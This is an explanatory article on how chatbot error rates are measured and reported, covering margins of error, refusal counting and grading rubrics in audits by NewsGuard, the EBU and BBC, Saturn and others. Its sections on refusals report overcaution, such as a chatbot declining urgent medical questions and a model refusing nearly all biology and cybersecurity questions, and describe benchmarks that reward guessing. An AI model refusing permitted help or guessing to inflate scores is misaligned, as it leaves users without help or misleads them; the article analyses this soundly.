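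Many audits are far smaller. For a benchmark of 198 questions asked once each, Miller calculates that the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect is 13.2 points. The same calculation for 40 questions gives about 30 points. Which? could probably detect smaller differences in its audit because it marked responses on a scale, which carries more information than marking them right or wrong. But its scores of 70 for AI Overviews, 69 for Gemini and 68 for Copilot, as TechRound lists them, are too close to establish an order. The 16-point gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is more likely to be real.

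### Why more answers are not always more evidence

Ten weeks of daily runs on 22 questions produce 1,540 responses per chatbot. For the invented chatbot with a 32% error rate, the formula with n = 1,540 gives a margin of about ±2 points. That margin is too small if the tester wants to generalize beyond those questions, because the responses still cover only 22 topics. If the tester had happened to pick two more questions that this chatbot always gets wrong, another ten weeks of runs would not reveal that the set was unusually hard.

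Miller therefore splits the uncertainty into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and the other from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second. The correct procedure is to average the runs for each question, then calculate the margin from the 22 averages. For the invented chatbot, the margin is about ±19 points after one day and ±16 after seventy days.

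Repeating a test helps more when the model's answers vary more between runs. In Miller's main example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Four runs narrow the margin of error by about 30% compared with a single run, and no number of runs can narrow it by more than about 42%. A tester who can collect 400 more responses should usually use them on new questions, unless the aim is to measure consistency, as it partly is for Full Fact.

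NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its 2026 guidance on statistics for AI evaluation. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider pool of questions they represent. Seventy runs can establish benchmark accuracy almost exactly while leaving generalized accuracy very uncertain. Publishers should therefore say which accuracy their margin of error applies to.

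Related questions cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34, so DROP was only as precise as a test of roughly 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, but grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. A tester has to plan for the number of independent passages or problems as well as the total number of questions, as the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) suggests.

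The audits of medical chatbots have the same structure. The BMJ Open audit found problems in half of 250 answers, which gives a margin of error of ±6 points if every answer is independent. But the 250 answers came from five chatbots responding to the same 50 prompts. If all five had always done equally well or badly on a prompt, there would be only 50 independent results and the margin would be ±14 points. The true margin is presumably between the two.

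The test of ChatGPT Health is a more extreme case, because its 64 responses cover only two conditions, with error rates of 88% and 16%. The overall rate of missed emergencies was 52%, and for 64 responses the formula gives a margin of error of ±12 points. But results for two conditions are very little help in predicting the rate for a third, so a range of 40% to 64% is far too narrow for emergencies in general.

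### Small samples and rates near zero

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the averages of large samples follow a bell-shaped curve around the true value. The curve is a poor approximation when there are few questions or the error rate is near 0% or 100%, and the formula can then give misleading or impossible results. If a chatbot makes no errors on 20 questions, p and the margin are both zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the chatbot never errs. If it makes one error, the formula gives 5% plus or minus 10 points, a range that includes negative error rates.

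Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They set the model's true accuracy themselves, so they could check whether each range contained it. Ranges that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller ones.

They recommend two alternatives, both of which take only a few lines of code. The Wilson interval, from 1927, adjusts the center and width of the range so that it stays between 0% and 100%. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results. If a model makes no errors on 20 questions, both methods put the upper limit on its error rate at about 16%. A product advertised as making "zero errors" on such a test could therefore get one answer in seven wrong.

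Miller largely agrees with Bowyer and colleagues in practice. Miller recommends the CLT for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands. They object that specialized tests often have only tens or hundreds, and that nobody can say in advance exactly how many are enough. They also found that Miller's correction for related questions fails on small tests, where only a Bayesian method that models how the questions are grouped gave reliable ranges. The choice of method makes less difference for a result like 20% wrong on 40 questions. The Wilson interval is about 10% to 35% and the simple formula gives 8% to 32%, and either range is much more informative than 20% alone.

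### Errors that the margin leaves out

A margin of error covers only chance variation, and often only one source of it. A publisher could calculate it from repeated runs, from the choice of questions, or from both, and get very different numbers. The checklist appended to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) calls for researchers to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, and whether a bar shows one standard error or a wider range. Readers can easily miss which range a chart uses. Epoch AI's charts, for instance, show one standard error on each side, about half the width of a 95% range.

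No version of the formula can correct for a biased set of questions. If a tester keeps mainly the questions that earlier models failed, a larger test will only estimate the error rate on hard questions more precisely. Similarly, a larger test of an outdated model, or of a model without the web search that most users have, will only estimate that version's error rate more precisely.

Faulty grading can also distort a result more than chance does. On 4,326 questions, a result of 91% correct has a margin of error of ±0.9 points. If 3% of the entries in the answer key are wrong, a model that knows the true answers to those questions loses 3 points, more than three times the margin. Adding more questions of the same quality would shrink the margin but not the 3-point loss.

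## Counting refusals

When a chatbot answers "I don't know", the tester can count the response as an error, include it in the total without counting it as an error, or exclude it from the total. That choice can change which of two models ranks higher, or whether chatbots seem to have got better or worse over a year.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

When OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, it also published their refusal rates, 52% and 1% respectively, so anyone can calculate all four measures.

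| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Share wrong of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Share wrong of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Share wrong of non-correct responses | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is ahead by 2 points on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini does better by more than 20 points on each of the three measures of wrong answers. Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, which the 26% doesn't show.

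To choose between the two models, a user has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini then scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The scores are equal when L is about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would accept about 25 extra wrong answers to gain one extra right one.

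The number of refusals also depends on what the tester tells the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). They first asked the questions alone, then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Refused |
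|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers on the same questions. It also put GPT-5-mini slightly ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, so o4-mini's lead in the first run seems to have come from guessing more often.

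The two runs also indicate how well GPT-5-mini chose what to refuse. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100, and gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, its guesses were right only about 9% of the time. Most of its refusals were therefore sensible, although they deprived the user of some right answers.

### NewsGuard's audits

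NewsGuard led with a different measure in 2025 than in 2024, and the trend it reported went from an improvement to a decline.

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts pick 10 false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Each chatbot gets all 30 prompts. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* classifies a response that refutes the claim as a debunk, and one that repeats it as misinformation, even if it urges caution. If the chatbot does neither, for example because it says it lacks the context to judge, the response is a non-response, which is NewsGuard's term for a refusal.

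NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found 18% misinformation, 31% non-responses and 51% debunks across ten chatbots. It added the first two to get a failure rate of 49% and called this an improvement on the previous month's 59%.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that misinformation had risen from 18% to 35% and non-responses had fallen to zero. This time the headline left out non-responses. As a share of attempted answers, misinformation rose less, from 26% to 35%. On the measure NewsGuard had used a year earlier, the chatbots had improved, from 49% to 35%.

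NewsGuard disclosed the change in refusals, describing a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. Its press release (2025) also says that the broader fail rate, which counts both misinformation and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%, only because chatbots had refused so often the year before. But the subtitle says that the "average fail rate doubles". Two weeks earlier, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had still defined the fail rate in the broader way, so the subtitle contradicts the text for anyone who knows the term.

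Both headlines make the change in the chatbots' usefulness look more clear-cut than it was. Debunks rose by 14 points and misinformation by 17. If a false answer does as much harm as a debunk does good, the net score fell slightly, from 33 to 30. If a false answer does less than about 80% as much harm, the chatbots became more useful.

The choice of month matters at least as much as the choice of measure. The table adds four audits, including the first, from July 2024, in which NewsGuard counted 90 false responses, 88 non-responses and 122 debunks.

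| Audit | False | Refused | Debunked | False, of attempted answers | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% | 49% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

From July 2024 to July 2025 every measure of failure fell, and the share of false responses dropped by a third. A month later that share was 35%. The chatbots are unlikely to have got that much worse in a month. The new set of ten claims probably explains much of the jump, although NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots in August rather than eleven. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's report on the June audit, Talbot and Olson (2025) attributed that month's high rate to breaking news, when false claims spread before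 reliable reporting appeared. Six of the eleven chatbots, for instance, repeated a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The near doubling therefore compares results from two different sets of ten claims, and comparing the two Julys would have supported a headline about falling error rates.

Refusals also can't explain every chatbot's results. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false ones almost half the time a year later. It had no refusals in 2024, so its result got worse on every measure. Claude's share of false answers stayed at 10%. Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%, but with 30 prompts that is a change from two false answers to five.

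The press mostly repeated the near doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gave the best account. It opens by saying that the rate had doubled, but immediately explains that companies had updated their chatbots to decline less often and search the web, and that both changes made them more useful for some prompts. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, also mentions that chatbots had stopped refusing, but the article's headline in Euronews says that one in three AI answers are false. The test covered only prompts about false claims, and a third of those prompts were attempts to produce misinformation. Desmarais also calls the shares of false answers "fail rates", NewsGuard's term for false answers and refusals combined. The near doubling also entered a database of AI incidents, through an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots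 Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025).

An earlier article mixed up the categories themselves. VOA's *'Garbage in, garbage out'* reported that chatbots in the September 2024 audit repeated misinformation 18% of the time and gave a non-response 38.33% of the time, for a fail rate of almost 40%. But the first two figures add up to more than 56%. NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) gives a non-response rate of 20.33% and a fail rate of 38.33%, so VOA had presented the fail rate as the non-response rate, nearly doubling the reported number of refusals.

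NewsGuard's public web pages gave less detail in 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, down from 35% in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025. The web page doesn't give a refusal rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the chatbots debunked more claims or declined more questions. The page for the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no rates, and readers have to fill out a form to download the report. This is partly why old figures stay in circulation. In May 2026, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) still cited the rise from 18% to 35%, although the January result had been out for almost three months.

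### Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate

According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 in autumn 2026, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 22% of the model's responses were wrong, and the other 10% were refusals or only partly right. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the 22% by the 32% of responses that were not correct, which gives about 70%. A reader could easily think that 70% of the model's answers are false, which is more than three times the real share.

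Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If r is the percentage right and w the percentage wrong, then r − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − r), so r is about 59 and w is about 5.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Refused or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
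| Net score | 46 | 54 |

(Some of these figures come from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or so.)

Gemini 4 Carbon gives up about 9 right answers in every 100 to avoid about 17 wrong ones. That trade suits a user who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Claude Fable 5.1 may be more useful to someone who checks every answer anyway.

The original version of the benchmark produced a similar reversal in September. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43 on the net score, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore got about 24% wrong. Astra's accuracy was not among the top three, which were all at least 65%, so it got at most about 21% wrong.

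A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than the 46 of third-placed Claude Fable 5.1, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It presumably refused nearly everything. OpenAI points out that recognizing its limits may be easier for a small model, since a model with no Māori can simply decline a question that requires it, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

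*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about an earlier set of results, misreads the measure. It defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, 142% of the answers would be either right or wrong. With the correct denominator, 88% of the remaining 46% were wrong, or about 40% of all answers, which fits the net score of 13 in the same article. For Claude Opus 4.5, the article gives 43% and 58%. These add up to only 101%, so the mistake is harder to notice, but the share of wrong answers was about 33%.

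### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Testers' choices about refusals may also affect how companies build their models. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, argue that language models keep making things up partly because the most prominent tests reward guessing. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model can gain a point by guessing but not by refusing. A model that guesses someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and final models, so over time they select models that guess.

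The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is L points and the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. The average score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, while a refusal scores 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than a threshold t, where

t = L/(1 + L).

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1, as in a net score, gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A tester can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold.

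No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of an elevator. They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the tester might tell the model that a wrong answer loses 1 point, so it should refuse if it is less than 50% sure. The tester can then vary the penalty and check whether the model adjusts how readily it refuses, as a student does in an exam with negative marking.

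"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the main benchmarks should adopt scoring rules that don't reward guessing, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards guessing. The paper examined ten benchmarks featured on well-known leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on that benchmark, "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful answer containing factual errors.

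They also tested whether the scoring rule affects a developer's incentive to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. They had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one, and otherwise it refused. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

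| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points. A developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out of all four models. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, all four scored higher with the check, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to give the developer a reason to include the check.

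Stating the penalty in the prompt also changed the ranking. When the prompt didn't mention the penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 had a net score of 7, GPT-5 had 5 and Grok 4 had 2. When the prompt stated the rule, the order reversed, with Grok 4 at 22, GPT-5 at 18 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 14. (These scores are without the consistency check, and Gemini 3 Pro came first either way.) On plain accuracy, without a stated rule, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had tied at 49%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and did not run a controlled comparison between models, so none of these rankings reliably shows which model is better. Still, the questions were the same each time, and only the scoring and the instructions changed.

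Kalai and colleagues report that with stated rules the consistency check helped at every penalty, including zero. But refusing makes no sense when there is no penalty, so at zero they replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. That step can raise accuracy by itself, so the result at zero is little evidence about whether a test that counts only right answers can encourage a model to refuse.

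A more basic weakness is that ordinary users rarely state how confident they want a chatbot to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are more realistic in this respect. GPT-5-mini refused 63% of questions by default and almost none when told to guess, so a score under a stated rule may be a poor guide to what users will get. An open rubric tests whether a model can control its guessing, but testers still have to ask questions the way the public does to measure how often the public gets false answers.

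### What a refusal costs

The formula above gives a refusal zero points, as if it did no harm. But if someone with worsening asthma asks whether to go to hospital tonight, a chatbot that says only that it can't give medical advice may leave them no better off than one that wrongly tells them to wait until tomorrow. NewsGuard makes a milder version of this point to defend its fail rate. It argues that a chatbot that avoids questions about the news is an incomplete product, and that developers increasingly want to do better.

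If a refusal loses R points and a wrong answer loses L, answering is worthwhile when p, the probability of being right, is greater than (L − R)/(1 + L). When a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75% if a refusal loses nothing, 50% if it loses 1 point, and zero if it also loses 3. A tester who thinks refusals are harmful can allow for this in the method of Kalai and colleagues by setting a lower penalty for wrong answers, but has to make that judgment for each kind of question.

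NewsGuard's fail rate is 100% minus the share of debunks, so a refusal counts the same as a false answer. The fail rate has the same flaw as accuracy, because guessing instead of refusing can't worsen a chatbot's result and may improve it. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots in the audits stopped refusing and gave false answers more often, but the fail rate fell, so anyone who watched only that rate would have welcomed the change. The fail rate probably didn't cause the change, because companies had commercial reasons to make chatbots answer more questions.

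Counting refusals as failures makes even less sense for NewsGuard's malicious prompts. If someone asks a chatbot to write up a hoax as news, a plain refusal seems fine, yet under NewsGuard's rules it would apparently count towards the fail rate unless the chatbot also refuted the hoax. VOA reports that malicious prompts produced around 70% of the false responses. If that share applies to the September 2024 audit, where 18% of 300 responses were false, the chatbots repeated falsehoods in about 38 of 100 responses to malicious prompts and about 16 of 200 (8%) responses to the others. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used only neutral and leading questions, in a test with NewsGuard, and found that chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time.

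The opposite mistake is to count only wrong answers. A program that refuses every question gets 0% of all questions wrong and has a 0% hallucination rate, while its error rate on attempted questions is undefined because it attempts none. Even a net score can make this program look good, though hardly anyone would want to use it. Only three models scored above zero when Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in 2025, so a program that always refused would have come fourth. It would also have beaten all four models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, because they all scored below zero without the consistency check. Kalai and colleagues take those negative scores as a sign of overconfidence, which is fair, since the prompt had told the models about the penalty.

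Models also refuse for different reasons, and a single count combines them. A model may not know the answer, or it may know but withhold it because its developer considers the subject dangerous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports Vals AI's finding that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting these refusals as ignorance would underrate what the model knows, but leaving them out would overrate its usefulness to a biologist.

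To avoid such refusals, Anthropic offers the option of passing flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the older model's answers in about 8% of the tasks in its overall index, mostly on scientific questions, some of them from AA-Omniscience. Its later results for Claude Fable 5.1 also carry a "fallback" label, so the 68% accuracy may include answers from another model. The combined score is the relevant one for customers who use the same arrangement, but it doesn't measure Claude Fable 5.1's own accuracy.

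Many responses also fall between an answer and a refusal. A chatbot might say "I would guess 1987". Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories are deliberately simple and don't capture such hedges. A chatbot might also decline to diagnose a symptom but tell the user to call an ambulance. A strict tester could record that as a refusal, even though it might be the best possible response.

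## Deciding which answers are wrong

After a tester decides that a response counts as an answer, someone has to judge whether it is wrong. Many long answers are partly right and partly wrong. A chatbot explaining how to file a British tax return online may get every step right but link to an outdated page and leave out the January 31 deadline.

The rubric determines how bad a fault has to be before it counts, how many kinds of fault the grader looks for, and whether the tester merges them into one verdict. Suppose a grader checks for five kinds of fault, and each occurs in 10% of answers, independently of the others. A tester who fails every answer with at least one fault will report an error rate of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the five faults always occurred together, the merged rate would be only 10%. A reader who sees only the merged rates can't tell that each fault is equally common in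 both cases.

### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU's 45% is a merged rate, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the method and counts behind it. The EBU and the BBC organized the study, in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and were not selected for difficulty. One broadcaster took part in two languages, so there were 23 sets of answers and 2,760 possible responses. Journalists marked 2,709 of these, and the percentages are based on those. Another 353 responses, to questions that some broadcasters added, bring the total above 3,000.

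The EBU excluded refusals from its 45% figure. This hardly affects the result, because the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. Even if all 17 had been among the shared questions, counting them as failures would have raised the figure by about 0.3 points.

The journalists rated each response on five criteria. They checked whether it was accurate, including in its direct quotes, and whether its sources supported its claims. They also judged whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions that were not in its source (which the EBU calls editorialization), and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".

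An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's response also gave the date of his death. Any grader would presumably call that error significant. Other cases are harder to judge. For example, a Gemini response to the BBC stated that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them. The response was wrong about who commits the offense, but roughly right about whether customers would still find the vapes in shops.

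The same ratings produce very different figures.

| What counts | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Significant issue with context | 14% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy, leaving out quotes | 17% |
| Significant issue with accuracy, including quotes | 20% |
| Significant issue with sourcing | 31% |
| Any significant issue | 45% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, even a minor one, leaving out quotes | 48% |
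| Any issue at all | 81% |

(The 17% and 48% are calculated from the EBU's counts for each assistant.)

A headline about answers with seriously wrong facts should have used 20%, while one about answers that a careful editor would change in some way could have used 81%. The 45% figure falls between them because it covers all five criteria but counts only significant issues. The rates of significant issues on the individual criteria add up to about 77%, so responses with any significant issue had them on an average of 1.7 criteria.

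The EBU doesn't give an overall rate that excludes sourcing, but its list of the best and worst questions is enough to estimate one. The share of responses with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9%, for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, to 48%, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The six highest rates average 44% and the six lowest 15%, and the rates for the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%. The overall rate was therefore between about 23% and 35%.

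Sourcing also explains Gemini's result.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, leaving out quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues but the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracies. Its quotes were worse, and when they count towards accuracy, all four assistants have significant inaccuracy rates between 18% and 22%. Only about 4% of Gemini's responses had a significant issue but no significant sourcing issue, compared with 22% of Copilot's. Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been 34%.

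Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its responses, and the EBU automatically counted each of these as having a significant issue. In 54%, it attributed claims to a broadcaster or other source in a way that was incorrect or impossible to check, for example by writing "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses.

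The test itself may have encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that this led Gemini to name the broadcaster without finding its articles. Few ordinary users would write such an instruction. But many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, which made the assistants' task easier than usual in that respect.

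Whether a missing link makes an answer wrong depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone who asks where Elon Musk was born and gets the right country without a link has lost little. But the sourcing category also includes links to pages that don't contain the claim. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that many of the numbers in ChatGPT's answer about Chinese exports were in neither of its sources, and a reader can't easily tell whether such numbers are true. Bad sourcing also hurts broadcasters, who get blamed for claims they never made. The audit should cover sourcing, but it shouldn't count an answer as false just because a link is missing.

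The EBU's wording blurred this distinction. Its tables use the term "significant issue", but the foreword says that "errors remain at high levels" and gives the 45% figure in the next sentence. Its press release headline says that assistants "misrepresent news content", and its summary page says that they do so "routinely". But a correct response that lacks a link does not misrepresent the news. Journalists who reported a 45% error rate were therefore following the EBU's wording.

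### Saturn's all-pass standard

Saturn went further than the EBU in merging faults, because its rubric has no middle grade. An answer failed if any figure, rule, warning or deadline required for that question was missing or wrong. Saturn put 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt, savings and other money matters to 18 models, five times each. The headline figure of 57% excludes one retired model, so it covers 17 models and about 10,300 answers.

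Marking an answer wrong if it misses any required element magnifies small failure rates. Suppose a model gets each element right 92% of the time, independently of the others. An answer that needs ten elements will pass about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), so the error rate is about 57%. A tester who gave partial credit for each correct element would report an error rate of 8% for the same answers.

The standard also makes questions with longer checklists look harder. At the same 92% per element, an answer that needs 7 elements passes 56% of the time and one that needs 25 passes 12%. Randall reports pass rates of 54% on Saturn's easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy, and 12% on its hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The hard questions surely were harder, but some of the gap may be due only to their longer checklists.

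Randall also gives the share of failed answers for some types of failure. Multiplying each share by 57% gives that type's share of all answers, assuming Saturn assigned each failed answer to one type.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
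| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

About 32% of all answers therefore failed because they left something out, and about 3.5% because the model invented a rule. The last row presumably includes the calculation errors and missing risk warnings mentioned by Actuarial Post, a trade site that ran the same headline as Professional Adviser. If the incomplete answers contained no false statements, between about 5% and 25% of all answers contained something false, which is still a lot for financial advice but far below 57%.

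There is a good argument for counting omissions as errors. A taxpayer who follows correct instructions but misses the deadline still gets a £100 penalty. Someone who notices a false statement can check it, but an answer without the deadline gives no sign that anything is missing. Omissions can also do more harm than this. Saturn found models advising people in debt to pay off the loans with the highest interest first. This is often sensible, but someone who is also behind on rent or council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs.

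However, a checklist can include items that matter little to a particular reader. A general warning that investments can fall in value matters less than the annual limit on pension contributions, but under an all-pass standard an answer that omits either one fails. Long answers that mention everything are more likely to pass, but people may find them harder to use. The standard also doesn't account for follow-up questions, although a user who asks "When do I have to do this?" will often get the missing deadline.

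The 57% is useful for judging how often someone could act on a single answer without checking anything else, provided that all of Saturn's required elements were essential. It is a poor guide to how often chatbots say false things about money. Saturn could have served both purposes by using the EBU's test of whether a fault is material. An answer would then fail for an omission only if the missing element could change what the reader does, and Saturn would report lesser omissions as a separate rate.

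Saturn has a commercial interest in the distinction. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (July 2026) reported that the firm was about to launch Project OS, an AI system meant to make regulated advice cheap enough for smaller clients. The launch was planned for September, the month in which Saturn published its test. People who can't afford an adviser are the most likely to use a free chatbot, so a high failure rate for chatbots helps to sell the product. Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, also called for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to regulate AI.

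The worst answers would count as serious errors under any rubric. Actuarial Post reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made a pension tax mistake that could have cost a saver £17,500, and that a Claude model invented a rule letting graduates who move abroad stop repaying their student loans. But these examples come from the small part of the 57% that nobody would dispute, and they make the rest look worse.

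Most headlines described every failure as a false answer. Professional Adviser reported that the advice was "inaccurate" 57% of the time, and Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* said that chatbots "get most financial questions wrong". Randall's headline also said "wrong", although the article's first sentence said "incorrect or incomplete", which is more accurate. Saturn, the publisher, had already blurred the distinction, as the EBU had, by saying in its own summary that the models "made mistakes" 57% of the time.

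### When human graders disagree

Even with a fixed rubric, two people can mark the same answer differently. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the source had said "preparation". RTVE considered the difference very relevant, but another journalist might have called it minor or missed it.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. It can be misleading when errors are rare, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

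κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here are two invented pairs of graders, each marking 100 answers.

| | Both pass | Both fail | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Strong chatbot | 84 | 4 | 12 | 88% | 0.33 |

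If the disagreements split evenly, each grader of the strong chatbot fails 10 answers and would report an error rate of 10%. The graders agree on 88% of all the answers, but on only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them failed. A tester who counts an answer as wrong only when both graders fail it will report 4%, and one who counts it when either grader does will report 16%. Publishers should therefore say how they settled disagreements, especially when the error rate is low.

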